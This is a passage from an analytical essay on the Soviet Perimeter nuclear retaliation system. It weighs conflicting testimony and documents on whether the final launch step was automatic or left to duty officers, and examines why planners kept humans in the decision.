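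Russian has a separate word for each mode, and officers use them as technical terms. Podvig reports that Victor Khalin, a retired major general who took part in an upgrade of the Kosvinsky Kamen post after 2005, wrote that it could now work in both modes. English writers are less careful, and Podvig himself, in the same article, calls a mode that needs no further human input "automated". A reader who finds either word in an account of Perimeter therefore has to check what happens at the fifth step before relying on it.

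Podvig doubts that it matters much whether a person or a circuit acts on the signal at a reserve post. He compares an operator who turns a key when a red light comes on with a circuit that carries the light's signal straight to the key. The result is the same if the operator always turns the key. The comparison holds only if the officers' orders or habits leave them no room for judgement.

An early plan for Perimeter, which Soviet planners later rejected, would have changed more than the fifth step. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* reports that leaders could have activated the command post in advance, after the first signs of an attack, and that the command missiles would then have launched unless an order to stop arrived within a certain time. The leaders would therefore have had to act to prevent a launch. In the procedure with three conditions, their silence can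 lead to a launch only if explosions have also occurred.

Using Perimeter involves three decisions, which different people would make at different times. Writers often blur them when they ask whether the system kept a "human in the loop". The leaders decide whether to send the preliminary command, which switches the system on. Someone has to assess whether the data show a real attack, first at the early-warning centres and later, perhaps, at the reserve post. A person or a machine then has to send the launch order.

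A system can keep people in one of these decisions and remove them from another. *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006), a post on Podvig's website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, translates part of an internal Central Committee document from 1985. In it Oleg Belyakov, who headed the committee's department for military industry, urged more attention to a proposal for a fully automated retaliatory system that the top command would activate in a crisis. Supporters could have claimed that people controlled this system because leaders would have switched it on, even though nobody would have fired it. In 1983, Petrov assessed an alarm but had no power to launch anything. An officer who turns the key whenever the light comes on does launch, but without assessing anything first.

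Podvig is more worried about automation early in the sequence, when people assess the warning data and leaders issue the preliminary command. Computers already do part of this work. A mistake at this stage can give authority to the reserve post before any bomb has fallen, but it cannot by itself meet the other two conditions.

### A false radar alarm

On 13 January 1978, a senior Communist Party official visited an early-warning radar site in the Soviet Far East. To show him how the system worked, the unit's commander ran the combat computer in training mode without notifying his superiors. The training data showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm went to every higher command centre, including the General Staff's. The early-warning army cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the simulated warheads were due to land. Podvig, who describes the incident, notes that nobody activated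 the retaliatory procedure.

Perimeter was not yet in service. If the same false alarm had happened in 1986, nobody had called it off in time, and the leaders had believed it and sent the preliminary command, the reserve post would have had its authorization. But two of the three conditions would have failed, because the sensors would have detected no explosions and the links to Moscow would still have been working. The officers would have had nothing to decide in automated mode, and the equipment would not have launched in automatic mode. Once the predicted time of impact passed without explosions, everyone would have known that the alarm was false.

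Both modes give the same result because the protection comes from waiting for explosions. Waiting would not have stopped the leaders from ordering a launch themselves during the alarm, since the Soviet system technically allowed launch on warning. Officers at the reserve post would have had no part in that decision in either mode.

The rejected plan with the stop order would have been far more dangerous in this case. Its published description doesn't mention explosions as a condition for launch. If the leaders had activated the command post because of the Far East alarm, which came from training data, and the stop order hadn't arrived in time, the missiles could have launched.

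### A real strike on Moscow

If warheads destroy Moscow, killing the leaders and wrecking the General Staff's command centre, the outcome depends first on whether the leaders have already sent the preliminary command.

If the attack is real, the sensors register explosions and the communication links go dead, so all three conditions hold. In automatic mode, the command missiles take off at once, and the surviving silo missiles follow. In automated mode, the officers see the same readings and have to choose. If they send the order, the result is the same after a delay of minutes or longer. If they refuse, no launch order leaves their post, and the attacker may escape retaliation unless another post acts. This is the only point, in a real attack or a false alarm, where having officers changes the outcome. They would be deciding whether to kill millions of people on behalf of a government that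 no longer existed, and because the attack had already proved real, refusing would not correct a false alarm.

If the leaders died before sending the preliminary command, neither mode would produce a launch. The reserve post would detect the explosions and the loss of contact, but it would have no authorization, and the command network would be physically unable to carry a launch order. Soviet leaders feared that a Pershing II strike could arrive within six minutes. Such a strike might have killed them before they sent the command if they spent those minutes trying to reach one another.

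A third possibility is that the leadership survives the destruction of Moscow. The General Secretary might have moved to a hardened command station outside the city, or an alternative General Staff centre might have survived with its links intact. The reserve post would then still be in contact, and in both modes it would wait for an order.

Leaders who feared a surprise strike therefore had a reason to send the preliminary command early, during a crisis and before any missile was in the air. That would close the gap that a six-minute attack could exploit. But one condition for launch would then already be met for days or weeks, and a launch in automatic mode would depend only on the sensors and the communication links. In automated mode it would also depend on the officers, whose judgement would matter most if a single nuclear weapon exploded by accident while the links to Moscow were down.

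## Whether Perimeter ever worked without people

Since 1993, former officials and researchers have contradicted one another about whether an officer or a circuit would have launched the command missiles. Often they are answering different questions: whether Soviet engineers could have made the missiles launch on sensor data alone, whether the military ever installed equipment for this at a working command post, and whether commanders ever switched it on. A witness who says that the system existed may mean that it was designed, installed or switched on.

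### The exchange in the New York Times

The public argument began with Blair's article of 8 October 1993. The Independent reported the next day that he was a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, a former Pentagon official and a former launch-control officer for Minuteman missiles. He knew from experience what an American missile crew did, but he relied on informants for the Soviet side.

Blair called the General Staff's message to the radio station "fail deadly". It contained part of the codes that otherwise stop lower ranks from launching missiles, so the station could then act independently. In 1993 he thought the message would probably go from the General Staff's war room under Moscow to a bunker at Chekhov, 40 miles to the south. The people in the bunker only had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures", and the rest was "totally automated".

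Blair's description of the crew does not show whether they had to act for a launch to happen, although many readers have taken his article as the main case for full automation. He says the station needed a team, which means it could not have fired from an empty bunker, but he does not explain what the team's procedures were. If they included turning a launch key, the team could have prevented a launch by doing nothing, and the station worked in what Russian officers call automated mode. If the team only looked after the power supply and the antenna, the station worked in automatic mode.

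The American officials who confirmed "key details" for Blair probably could not have learned whether Perimeter worked without people by tracking the missiles fired in the November 1984 exercise. No nuclear weapon exploded during the exercise, and the General Staff was running it, so the real conditions for the station to launch were not met. Either technicians fed the station false readings or its crew sent the order by hand, and Blair does not say which.

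Yarynich answered him in the same newspaper with *The Doomsday Machine's Safety Catch*. One printed citation dates the reply to 1 February 1993, eight months before the article it answers, so the year was apparently 1994. The headline implies that the machine existed and had a safeguard, but newspapers often write headlines themselves. Accounts that draw on Yarynich are a better guide to his view. Thompson and *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* both describe a system in which a person decides whether to launch.

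Yarynich had served in the missile forces and spoke under his own name, whereas Blair's informants are anonymous. But he admired the system, which gave him some reason to defend it. History News Network's *Russians had an actual Doomsday Machine* reprints the opening of Thompson's 2009 article, in which Yarynich calls Perimeter "very, very nice" and says, "We remove unique responsibility from high politicians and the military." He could have meant that responsibility passed to officers in a bunker or to a machine, and the remark doesn't show which.

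Burr and Savranskaya list two works published after the exchange that describe the system as operational with an automatic trigger: Steven Zaloga's history *The Kremlin's Nuclear Sword* (2002) and another newspaper article by Blair, from 2003. In 2006 a reader of Podvig's website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, quoted some of the 2003 article to him. The quoted lines describe radio stations near Moscow launching the command missiles by remote control, and the command missiles can then launch almost the whole missile force "without human intervention". Podvig correctly answered that, in those lines, Blair was confusing launch without crews with an automatic decision to retaliate.

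### Four Soviet witnesses

Hines and his colleagues had asked Soviet officials about this before Blair's article appeared. Four of the men they interviewed between December 1992 and September 1993 discussed an automatic trigger, which they or their interviewers called the Dead Hand. The four could not have been repeating the article, but any of them might have been one of Blair's unnamed sources.

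| Witness | Position | Date and form of the record | Claim about the automatic trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varfolomei Korobushin | First deputy chief of staff of the missile forces, responsible for control systems | 10 December 1992, from notes | In place but switched off, for use in a crisis |
| Andrian Danilevich | General Staff adviser on doctrine | 14 December 1992, from a tape | An idea that was rejected and not developed in practice |
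| Vitalii Kataev | Senior adviser in the Central Committee's defence-industry department | 23 June 1993, from notes | One of two ways to launch the command missiles |
| Viktor Surikov | Deputy director of TsNIIMash, the missile industry's main research institute | 11 September 1993, from notes | He designed it, and the military turned it down |

Korobushin made the strongest claim. The interviewer had asked about Presidential Directive 59, an American policy that seemed, from published accounts, to call for early strikes on the Soviet leadership. According to Hines and colleagues' record of the interview, Korobushin replied that the directive would have been futile, because a system was in place that would launch all the remaining missiles even if every leader and command centre were gone. He said a combination of light, radioactivity and overpressure would set it off, and nobody would need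 to push a button. When the interviewer asked whether an earthquake could trigger it, Korobushin answered that "the system is not on" and was to be activated only during a crisis.

Hines (1995) recalls in *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985*, his doctoral thesis based on the interviews, that Korobushin said this somewhat spontaneously and with anger. Korobushin was telling an American that an American plan to kill his country's leaders could not have worked, which gave him a reason to make the system sound as certain as possible. He also overstated things elsewhere in the conversation, saying that the Soviet side had never considered limited nuclear strikes, even in theory, though he said in the same answer that he had suggested exercises with such strikes to Sergei Akhromeev, later chief of the General Staff, who refused. Still, he had led the commission that tested the command missile,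 and few people were better placed to know what equipment the missile forces had.

Kataev gave the most detailed description. He told Hines that the command missiles could be launched in two ways. One was an ordinary order from the centre, for use when too little time remained for normal launch procedures. The other was the Dead Hand, in which a decision maker in Moscow would "unblock" a mechanism that prevented firing, which would pass control to automatic triggers at the command missiles. Each trigger would launch its own missile when its sensors detected the light, seismic shock, radiation or change in atmospheric density from a nuclear strike. Kataev stressed that leaders would unblock the system only under extreme threat, expecting to all be dead by the time it fired.

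The arrangement Kataev described has no reserve command post and no duty officers. It differs from Blair's, in which a single radio station gathers the data and sends an order to distant command missiles. The November 1984 exercise matched Blair's description. The Yuzhnoye bureau's history of the flight tests mentions a command post for launching the rocket remotely, but no sensors at the silo. Kataev may have been describing a design that existed only on paper, or a feature that the tests did not cover.

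Kataev's dates are also a problem. Hines's thesis, citing Kataev, places the command missiles in service by the mid- to late 1970s and the automatic trigger by the late 1970s. But the first command missile did not fly until 26 December 1979, so a trigger for these missiles could not have been operational before then. In the interview record, Kataev says only that the missiles were "definitely operational by the early 1980s", and he was answering a question about the missiles, not the trigger. Even that date is several years before Perimeter went on combat duty.

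Kataev and Korobushin agree, but they were not independent witnesses. Korobushin gave his interview in Kataev's office, and Kataev joined in. Kataev had therefore heard Korobushin's account before giving his own six months later. Hines and colleagues explain in their preface that they tried to question people separately, so that interviewees would not intimidate one another or give a common answer, but that they sometimes could not.

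### Danilevich's two answers

Danilevich is the main witness against an automatic trigger, though parts of his interview seem at first to support one. Hines said that others had described a system that launched command missiles automatically. In the transcript published by the National Security Archive, Danilevich replies that the Americans had such a system and that the Soviets built the same type. He says a missile would take off and signal "the automatic use of the remaining nuclear weapons", but only after seismic activity had shown that a massive nuclear strike had taken place.

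Hines objected that someone had to push a button to launch the rocket in the American system, which used a Minuteman missile with a radio payload. "Yes, that's right," Danilevich said, and added that the missile was launched and the signal was then transmitted automatically. The transcript leaves unclear whether he was agreeing that a Soviet officer also had to push a button or only accepting the correction about the American system.

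A little later Hines asked directly about systems that would guarantee retaliation after the leadership and the command centres had been destroyed. Danilevich said that both countries had had such ideas and that they were very dangerous. He concluded that "this idea was rejected and it was not developed in practice". The tape is hard to make out just before this conclusion, and the transcriber has put "not being realized?" in brackets, but the conclusion itself is clear and does not depend on the unclear words.

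The two answers are consistent if he was talking about different things. The first described the command missile, which the Soviet Union built and which passed on a launch order automatically. The second described a machine that would decide to send the order, which he said his side had turned down. He used the word "automatic" loosely for both. Later in the interview, he listed the places a launch command could come from, ending with "the system of automatic missiles".

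Later summaries have made Danilevich's denial sound firmer than it was. Burr and Savranskaya quote him as declaring that the Soviets found such systems "too dangerous and unreliable" and "halted their development", but those words come from the study's summary of what he said. On the tape he called automation dangerous, but he did not call it unreliable or mention a halted development programme. The same summary reports that "several of the interviewees" described the trigger as deployed for crises. Only Korobushin and Kataev did so in the four interviews it cites.

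### The man who said he designed it

Surikov is the most useful of the four because he claimed that he and his subordinates had designed the system. He told Hines and colleagues that it included seismic, light and radiation sensors that would launch the command missiles if the leaders were dead or unable to communicate. He presented it to Iurii Mozzhorin, who directed his institute, and to Oleg Baklanov, the Central Committee secretary responsible for the military industry. Both approved it, but Akhromeev then rejected it. According to Surikov, Akhromeev was acting on Korobushin's advice, and the trigger "was never realized".

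Surikov's admission that the system had never been built is more believable than a boast would be, because engineers do not usually gain anything by claiming that their own project failed. He may have resented Korobushin, and a grudge could explain why he named him, but not why he made this admission to an American. He also contradicted Kataev, although the two worked closely together at the Moscow institute that helped Hines arrange the interviews.

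If Surikov was right, Korobushin knew the design in detail and had recommended against it, but then told Hines that it was in place. Korobushin may have been bluffing, or still defending Soviet deterrence out of habit. Danilevich said in his interview that the official threat to answer a single warhead with the whole arsenal had been propaganda, and that in a real crisis the leaders would have met to discuss what to do. Korobushin had spent his career repeating such threats and might well have repeated one to Hines. Alternatively, he may have opposed Surikov's design because the missile forces already had something that did the same job. Both men would then have been telling the truth, but no other witness mentions a second device.

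Three of the witnesses, Korobushin, Kataev and Surikov, seem to have had the same design in mind, since all three said the sensors measured light and radiation. Kataev and Surikov added seismic shock, and Korobushin and Kataev added some form of pressure or density. Later descriptions of the reserve post hardly mention radiation sensors, but these three accounts are evidence that they were at least planned. The three men seem to disagree more about whether the trigger was built than about what it was.

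### Which of them to believe

In June 1993 Hines asked Iurii Kirshin to compare Korobushin with Danilevich, to find out whose word should count for more. Kirshin was a retired major general who had headed a strategy department in the General Staff. He answered that Korobushin had great technical knowledge but would not necessarily have known the purpose of the orders he carried out, because a small group in the General Staff kept the most sensitive scenarios to itself. Danilevich had belonged to that group and was among the best-informed officers in the armed forces.

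This comparison helps Danilevich less than it seems, because Hines had asked about doctrine, giving first strikes and selective strikes as examples. Whether a particular device was fitted to a command missile is a technical question, and on those Kirshin's answer favours Korobushin. Danilevich would have known whether the General Staff had adopted automatic retaliation as a policy, but he might not have known about equipment that the missile forces had installed and left disconnected. Surikov's testimony fills this gap, since he was a technical man and he too denied that the trigger had been built.

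Hines called the evidence mixed. He concluded that the command missiles had very probably been deployed and that the institute had designed the automatic trigger and possibly tested a prototype. He found it unclear whether the trigger had ever been "fully deployed and activated". He cited Blair's article on this point, so his study should not count as independent confirmation of Blair, even though the interviews came first.

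### Belyakov's complaint of 1985

All of this testimony dates from after the Cold War. The only document from the time is Belyakov's 1985 Central Committee paper on making the strategic forces more effective. In the sentence Podvig translated on the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, Belyakov complains about the neglect of a proposal "to create a fully automated retaliatory strike system" for use in a crisis. He considers the proposal extremely important militarily and politically, and adds in brackets that the adversary would be notified.

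Belyakov was writing for colleagues, so he had no reason to impress or mislead an American, and he wrote at the time rather than from memory. As head of the department for military industry, he would almost certainly have known about Perimeter, which had just gone on duty. Since he still asked for a fully automated system to be created, he evidently did not think Perimeter was one.

Belyakov's complaint conflicts especially with Kataev's account, because Kataev was a senior adviser in what appears to be the same department. If an automatic trigger had been working since the early 1980s, as Kataev's account implies, his own chief was asking in 1985 for something the country already had. The complaint fits Surikov's account much better, since in both, people on the industrial side wanted automatic retaliation and did not get it. Hines places Akhromeev's decision after September 1984, when Akhromeev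 became chief of the General Staff, which would put it close to the date of the complaint. The decision could have come earlier, since Hines's own chronology describes Akhromeev as already the "shadow chief" in 1983 and 1984.

Belyakov's single sentence is limited evidence. He was promoting a proposal, and people who do that tend to exaggerate how badly others have neglected it. His department also had an incomplete view of military practice. Kataev told Hines that its specialists did not control what the army did with its weapons, and that the generals studied some options inside "their own little box". Belyakov was therefore better placed to know what industry had built than what instructions the duty officers had.

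The scope of the proposal is also uncertain. A "retaliatory strike system" could mean a switch that replaced the officers at one reserve post, or a much larger system that ran from the warning radars to the bombers. If Belyakov meant the larger system, a single post might already have had an automatic setting. The translation is ambiguous too, because "automated", in strict Russian usage, leaves the last step to a person. The word "fully" and Podvig's comparison with the machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove* make it fairly clear that he read the Russian as meaning a launch without a person.

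Belyakov's paper also cannot show what happened after 1985. The leadership might have taken up the proposal the following year. The lack of any announcement to the United States does not count against this, since Belyakov wanted the adversary notified when the system was activated in a crisis, not when it was built.

Podvig has drawn two conclusions from the document. In 2006 he wrote that the Soviet Union never built the automatic machine, and he told a reader that Perimeter "did not and does not have" an automatic response. In September 2026 he cited the same document as evidence that the system "was not operated in automatic mode back then", but maintained that it could have been. The earlier conclusion is closer to Belyakov's wording, which treats the automatic system as a proposal and so implies that it did not yet exist. The later one is more cautious about what the equipment could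 do. The document supports both conclusions about practice in 1985, but not the added claim that the system could already operate automatically.

### The mountain command post and the reports of 2026

Podvig was responding to an investigation of the command post at Kosvinsky Kamen in the Urals, known officially as Object 1335. The Danish investigative outlet Danwatch worked on it with The Sunday Times and the Dossier Center, and published *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* on 26 September 2026. In 2024, Danwatch's reporters collected more than two million Russian military procurement documents from a public database, using scripts and servers in Russia, Kazakhstan and Belarus. They also interviewed former soldiers from the base and a Russian major general.

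The documents record thousands of orders for Object 1335 between 2018 and 2024. Danwatch calculates that the steel was enough for three Eiffel Towers and the cement enough for a high-rise of 30 to 40 storeys, and it counts more than 600 kilometres of electric cable. Other deliveries included rock-drilling equipment, ventilation systems designed for mines, and protective gear for chemical and radioactive materials. Danwatch says analysts had believed for decades that the site was dormant, and it concluded that Russia had reactivated a doomsday system.

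The purchases are good evidence of a very large building project, but they show little about how the decision to launch would be made, because a command post needs cement, cable and ventilation whether an officer or a circuit sends the order. The wiring connecting a sensor to a launch key would hardly show up among 600 kilometres of cable.

Four days later, Podvig, who is quoted in the Dossier Center's version of the story, rejected the idea that the system had been reactivated. He argued that it had never been switched off, and that a command post able to survive an attack is a normal part of any nuclear force. He added that Object 1335 is only one of many reserve command posts, though an important one because it was designed to withstand a direct nuclear hit.

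Podvig's best evidence is the chronology of the military unit that runs the site, which the Dossier Center found on a poster. It records a decision in February 1981 to plan an object called Grot ("grotto") as a backup central command post for the missile forces, and describes the work begun in 1982 as continuing "to the present day". A unit is likely to flatter itself in its own history, but it would be odd to invent forty years of continuous work. Podvig has the better case on reactivation, because Danwatch's documents begin with a surge in spending in 2018, and an increase in work does not show that the post was idle before.

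The plan may also have come from an earlier design described in the 1993 interviews. Aleksei Kalashnikov, who had chaired the missile forces' committee on science and technology, recalled designing two spherical command centres to go inside mountains, one for the General Staff and one for the command of the missile forces. He said the country lacked the communications to support them. He did not name Kosvinsky Kamen or say whether anyone built the centres, but their design resembles the globe-shaped bunker in which Hoffman places the three duty officers.

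The most important statement about automation in the 2026 reports comes from the retired general Victor Khalin, who said the upgraded system can work "both in automated and in automatic mode". The Dossier Center quoted this from something he had published, and Podvig reproduced the Russian. Khalin worked on the upgrade after 2005 and used the two technical terms side by side, so he can hardly have confused them. No other named participant has described an automatic mode so plainly since Korobushin and Kataev.

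He wrote that the system *can* work this way. He did not say which mode the post normally uses, who would choose between them, or whether anyone has tried the automatic mode outside a test. His statement also concerns equipment fitted after 2005, which shows little about what officers had in 1985, when Object 1335 was still in the early years of construction.

Podvig maintains that the capability already existed in the 1980s. He cites no witness or document and seems to infer this from his understanding of the procedure, since equipment that can check the three conditions for a launch could also act on them. The argument is sound about what was possible, but it does not show that anyone had set the equipment up to do so. Khalin's phrase "after the upgrade" could just as well mean that the upgrade added the automatic mode. Podvig thinks the modes differ little at this stage of the procedure,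 which may be why he discusses the date only briefly.

### What the evidence supports

By the mid-1980s Soviet engineers could very probably have built a version of Perimeter that launched without an officer. The command missiles had already passed their tests, and Surikov's team had designed the sensors and the trigger. Even Danilevich, who said that his side rejected the idea, did not say that they couldn't build it. How well such a trigger would have worked is unknown, because no record of a test with real sensors has come to light. It might have launched the command missiles after an earthquake or failed to detect a nuclear strike.

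It is much less likely that the military had installed an automatic trigger when Perimeter went on duty. Surikov and Danilevich, who came from different sides of the Soviet system, both denied it. Belyakov wanted such a trigger, and the complaint he wrote at the time shows that he evidently believed he did not have one. The evidence for a trigger comes from Korobushin, who knew the equipment but was making a point to a former enemy, and Kataev, who had heard Korobushin and whose dates do not fit. Blair's anonymous informants described a crewed station. On balance, the evidence suggests that the last step still required officers in 1985, though a single technical document from the missile forces could overturn that conclusion. An automatic mode has probably been available at Object 1335 for some years, following its upgrade. Khalin's statement to that effect is short and reaches English readers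 at third hand, but he worked on the upgrade, and nobody with comparable access has contradicted him.

No witness claims that commanders ever put the system into automatic mode. Korobushin, who insisted more strongly than anyone that the trigger existed, said that it was off. Kataev described unblocking it as a step for the worst moment of a crisis. He remembered his department treating the early 1980s as a pre-war period and keeping someone on duty every night, but he did not say that anyone had unblocked the system. Khalin wrote only about what the equipment can do. The evidence points strongly against automatic operation in peacetime, in Soviet times or since. In a crisis, however, Korobushin and Kataev thought that the leaders would have used the trigger, if it existed.

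## Why the planners kept duty officers

Marshal Akhromeev reportedly rejected the automatic trigger on Korobushin's advice, but he left no explanation. Surikov, who reported the rejection, gave no reason for it either. Hines interviewed Akhromeev in February 1991 but first heard of the trigger in December 1992, after Akhromeev had died. Korobushin, who told him about it, did not mention any advice against it.

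Later accounts suggest four reasons for keeping officers in the decision: sensors and computers could err, leaders feared an unauthorised launch more than a weak response, someone had to judge whether retaliation still made sense, and some of the people involved may have had moral objections. Only Danilevich gave a reason while discussing the trigger itself. The other evidence concerns what Soviet leaders and officers said or did about nuclear weapons in general, so its application to the officers in the bunker is an inference.

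### The danger of a false launch

Danilevich told Hines that automatic retaliation was dangerous "because automation is automation", and that it could start a nuclear war by accident. Any device that relies on sensors will sometimes misread them, and if it can also launch missiles, one misreading could start a war that nobody could call off. That risk is enough to reject the device, but to replace it with officers, planners also had to believe that a person would catch some of its mistakes. Danilevich did not say this about the duty officers. However, the military had already responded to the false warnings from geese by involving several people in the decision.

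The risk depended on which data the machine would use. In Hoffman's account, as quoted by The Independent, computers would have stored early-warning data and data on the attack itself, then ordered retaliation "without human control". Such a machine could have acted on false warnings from satellites and radars. Surikov's design used seismic, light and radiation sensors, which respond to explosions, so geese could not have triggered it. Danilevich did not say which design he thought was dangerous.

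Hines raised the obvious objection that leaders could leave the system off until a crisis. To illustrate with an invented failure rate, suppose the trigger had a 1 in 10,000 chance of launching falsely on any day it was on. The chance of a false launch would be about 31 percent if it were left on for ten years, but about 0.3 percent if it were on only for a month of crisis. The remaining risk would come in the weeks when forces were on high alert and an accidental explosion was more likely than usual.

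Danilevich explained why nobody needed such a system any more, without addressing the objection. Mobile missiles and submarines could survive an attack, he said, and the launch command could come from any of several centres, including those of the navy and the strategic air force. He also said that modern warning systems left time to gather "a whole quorum of decision makers". These points fit 1992 better than the years when the military was considering the trigger. By his own account, a Pershing II took only six minutes to arrive, and those missiles were gone by 1991 under the superpowers' 1987 treaty. The Soviet Union began deploying the road-mobile SS-25 only in 1985. His warning about accidental war would have applied just as well in 1984.

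### The fear of an unauthorised launch

Khromov told Podvig in 2002 about a rule that an unauthorised launch should be about as likely as a catastrophic asteroid collision. The rule is striking evidence that Soviet designers feared a launch nobody had ordered. It covered the whole command system, which Perimeter later became part of.

Podvig's account gives no number for this probability. Astronomers now estimate that an asteroid a kilometre across, large enough to cause a global disaster, hits the Earth roughly once in 500,000 years. No series of tests could show directly that a command system was that safe. Engineers can only approach that level of safety by combining safeguards that fail independently. Three such safeguards, each with a 1 in 80 chance of failing in a given year, would all fail in the same year about once in 512,000 years. The calculation is wrong if one cause, such as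 a disloyal officer with access to all three, can defeat them together. That risk may be why the designers studied how many people should take part in the decision.

The trigger with the invented failure rate would have failed this standard. Its 0.3 percent chance of a false launch in a month of crisis is about 1,500 times what the rule would allow in a year. But the designers might not have counted such a launch as unauthorised, since the leaders themselves would have switched the trigger on.

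Political leaders had kept nuclear weapons away from military commanders from the beginning. Podvig writes that for the first decade the nuclear industry, rather than the armed forces, stored and assembled the weapons and delivered them to the troops. In 1958 a separate branch of the defence ministry, the 12th Main Directorate, took over and kept the weapons in its own depots. The early ballistic missiles were kept on duty without warheads, and there is no sign that Soviet bombers ever patrolled with nuclear weapons on board. A commander who wanted to start a nuclear war on his own would first have had to obtain the warheads.

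Podvig attributes the earliest arrangements to the fact that the first weapons came as components that only specialised crews could assemble. The Communist Party's distrust of its generals probably played a part too. The leadership gave up some control when it wanted its forces ready sooner. Ships' crews took custody of nuclear torpedoes and missiles once these were aboard, and from the second half of the 1960s missile crews took custody of armed missiles in their silos. Devices that could physically block a launch came later.

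The General Staff then worked to close this gap. Akhromeev told Hines that it set out in the early 1970s to ensure absolute control over nuclear weapons, and that by the middle of the decade it was confident it had succeeded. Danilevich also recalled that measures "to ensure that no one could launch a weapon" came first, and that work on the opposite problem, how to guarantee a launch, came only afterwards. Korobushin added that if a conventional attack threatened to overrun the silos, the missile forces planned to blow up their own missiles rather than fire them. He had a motive for saying this, since he offered it as proof that his side never intended to strike first. If true, it shows that the military would rather lose missiles than let a local emergency force their use.

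The General Staff also had good reason to worry about a weak response. Aleksei Kalashnikov, of the missile forces' science committee, calculated that the country could launch only 2 percent of its missiles after a full-scale attack. Two research institutes put the figure at 6 and 10 percent. Kalashnikov blamed poor communications, noting that a single military cable linked Moscow to the Far East. Command missiles would help with this whether an officer or a circuit launched them. If he was right, keeping the officers would have weakened the response very little.

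None of this shows that a circuit was more likely than a person to launch without permission. Leaders who feared only disloyalty might well have preferred a circuit, since it can malfunction but cannot be disloyal.

### Why distrustful leaders would rely on officers

The United States gave some senior officers advance authority to use nuclear weapons in stated circumstances, an arrangement known as predelegation. Blair (2014) wrote that the Soviets avoided predelegation because it was "anathema in a political culture of top-down, centralized control", and that they built an apparatus to automate retaliation instead. On this reading, the Soviet Union would want an automatic system because it distrusted its officers. It would then seem very odd for Perimeter to leave the last decision to officers in a bunker, as it is usually described as doing.

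Blair probably overstates the taboo on delegation. In Podvig's account, planners in the 1960s assumed that the military command would have time in a crisis to send orders and, "if necessary, delegate the authority to launch". They were willing to delegate during a crisis, but not in peacetime. Perimeter's procedure also delegated authority only in a crisis, and several safeguards kept the officers from using it early.

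| Safeguard | What it prevents | When the protection ends |
|---|---|---|
| Physical block on the command network | Anyone sending a launch order in peacetime | When the leaders send the preliminary command |
| Conditional authority | A reserve post acting on its own initiative | When the preliminary command authorizes the post and the other conditions hold |
| Split unlock codes | The crew of the post composing a valid order | When the General Staff sends the missing part |
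| Checks for explosions and lost contact | A launch before an attack, or while the leaders can still give orders | When the post has confirmed both |

Under the split codes that Blair described, a rebellious crew's transmissions could not launch the missiles in the silos until the General Staff sent its part of the code. But this did not protect politicians from the General Staff. Blair claimed that the military had all the codes needed to order a full attack without the president, whereas in Podvig's account the peacetime block stays in place until the leaders authorize the preliminary command.

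In a crisis, the peacetime block and the split codes would stop restraining the officers at about the same time. The danger from the officers would then depend on how the post enforced the checks for explosions and lost contact. If its equipment physically prevented the crew from sending an order until both checks were complete, the officers could withhold a launch but could not cause one that an automatic trigger would not also have caused. Replacing them with such a trigger would therefore have helped only leaders who feared that the officers would refuse to fire, not those who feared an unauthorised launch.

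If the checks were only written instructions, a crew with complete codes could have fired too early, and a circuit would have been safer in that respect. Podvig writes that the post "would have to establish" the loss of the leadership, which could describe a lock or a written rule. In Blair's account, electronic devices detect the explosions and the break in communications and then compose the order, which suggests a lock. But in the same account, the crew has only mechanical tasks. The answer to why the planners kept duty officers therefore depends on wiring that no published account describes.

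The puzzle also assumes that civilian leaders made the choice. If Surikov was right, a marshal made it on a general's advice. By Danilevich's account, the political leadership took little interest in nuclear planning at the time. Party leaders may have distrusted the military, but the officers who ran the General Staff had less reason to distrust a crew they had picked themselves. These officers may have trusted the crew more than a device from an industrial institute.

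### Judging whether to retaliate

An attack might be an accident, or so small that answering it with every surviving missile would make things worse. A trigger that fired them all would have ruled out a smaller response or none. Khromov thought that Soviet leaders might have let a single missile or explosion pass. Danilevich said that staff officers could prepare a thousand scenarios and reality might turn out to be "the 1,001st", so decisions had to depend on the situation. By the 1980s, General Staff exercises included limited exchanges, in which the Soviet side might answer twenty American nuclear strikes with fifteen of its own.

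Officials outside the General Staff had thought less about this. Hines asked Kataev and his colleague Viktor Popov what the Politburo would have done about two or three missiles aimed at remote bases in Siberia. After a long pause, Kataev said he did not know. It seemed to Hines that neither man had considered the question before.

This testimony is good evidence that the leaders wanted to keep a choice, but little evidence of why the planners kept officers in the bunker. The leaders could keep their choice by waiting for explosions before sending the launch order. A small or accidental strike would probably have left some link to Moscow working, so the leaders would have handled it and the duty officers would never have gained the power to fire. The officers would have had to decide after the state had lost its leaders and its main command centre. As far as anyone has reported, they had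 only one order to give and could not choose a smaller response.

The planners may have wanted an officer in the bunker who could spare any survivors by withholding the strike. Danilevich said that by the 1980s planners had concluded that the Soviet Union's own strike would destroy it, "so that we could not strike at all". The analyst Vitalii Tsygichko, who had worked in General Staff research, remembered a hope that some pocket of civilisation would survive undamaged, perhaps in Siberia. But neither man connected these views with the duty officers. The General Staff also went on building systems to make retaliation certain, which is hard to reconcile with wanting someone who could call it off.

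### Moral objections

Most of the evidence for moral objections concerns Yarynich. West Hawaii Today (2012) reports that he visited Perimeter's spherical bunkers in the early 1980s and later had "grave doubts" about the systems he had spent his career perfecting. The specific doubts it mentions are practical. He thought it was stupid to keep Perimeter secret, because it could deter only an adversary who knew about it. He also questioned keeping nuclear forces ready to fire at short notice. Someone who objects to a weapon's secrecy wants it to deter better and may have no moral objection to it. He was still praising Perimeter in 2009, in remarks that History News Network reprints.

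Hoffman's statement that Soviet leaders had second thoughts about full automation is not clear evidence either, since they could have been worried that the device might misfire. On the industrial side, Surikov, the superiors who approved his design and Belyakov all favoured an automatic system, and none of them is known to have thought it wrong to leave the decision to a machine.

Moral unease could have influenced officers without leaving any trace, because in 1984 an officer who found the automatic trigger repugnant would have had a better chance of stopping it by arguing that it was unreliable than by objecting on moral grounds. But for planners who wanted retaliation to be certain, a crew that might refuse to launch was a problem. Danilevich worried that nobody might be willing to press the button, which is an argument for the automatic trigger.

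### Neglect, cost and unfinished technology

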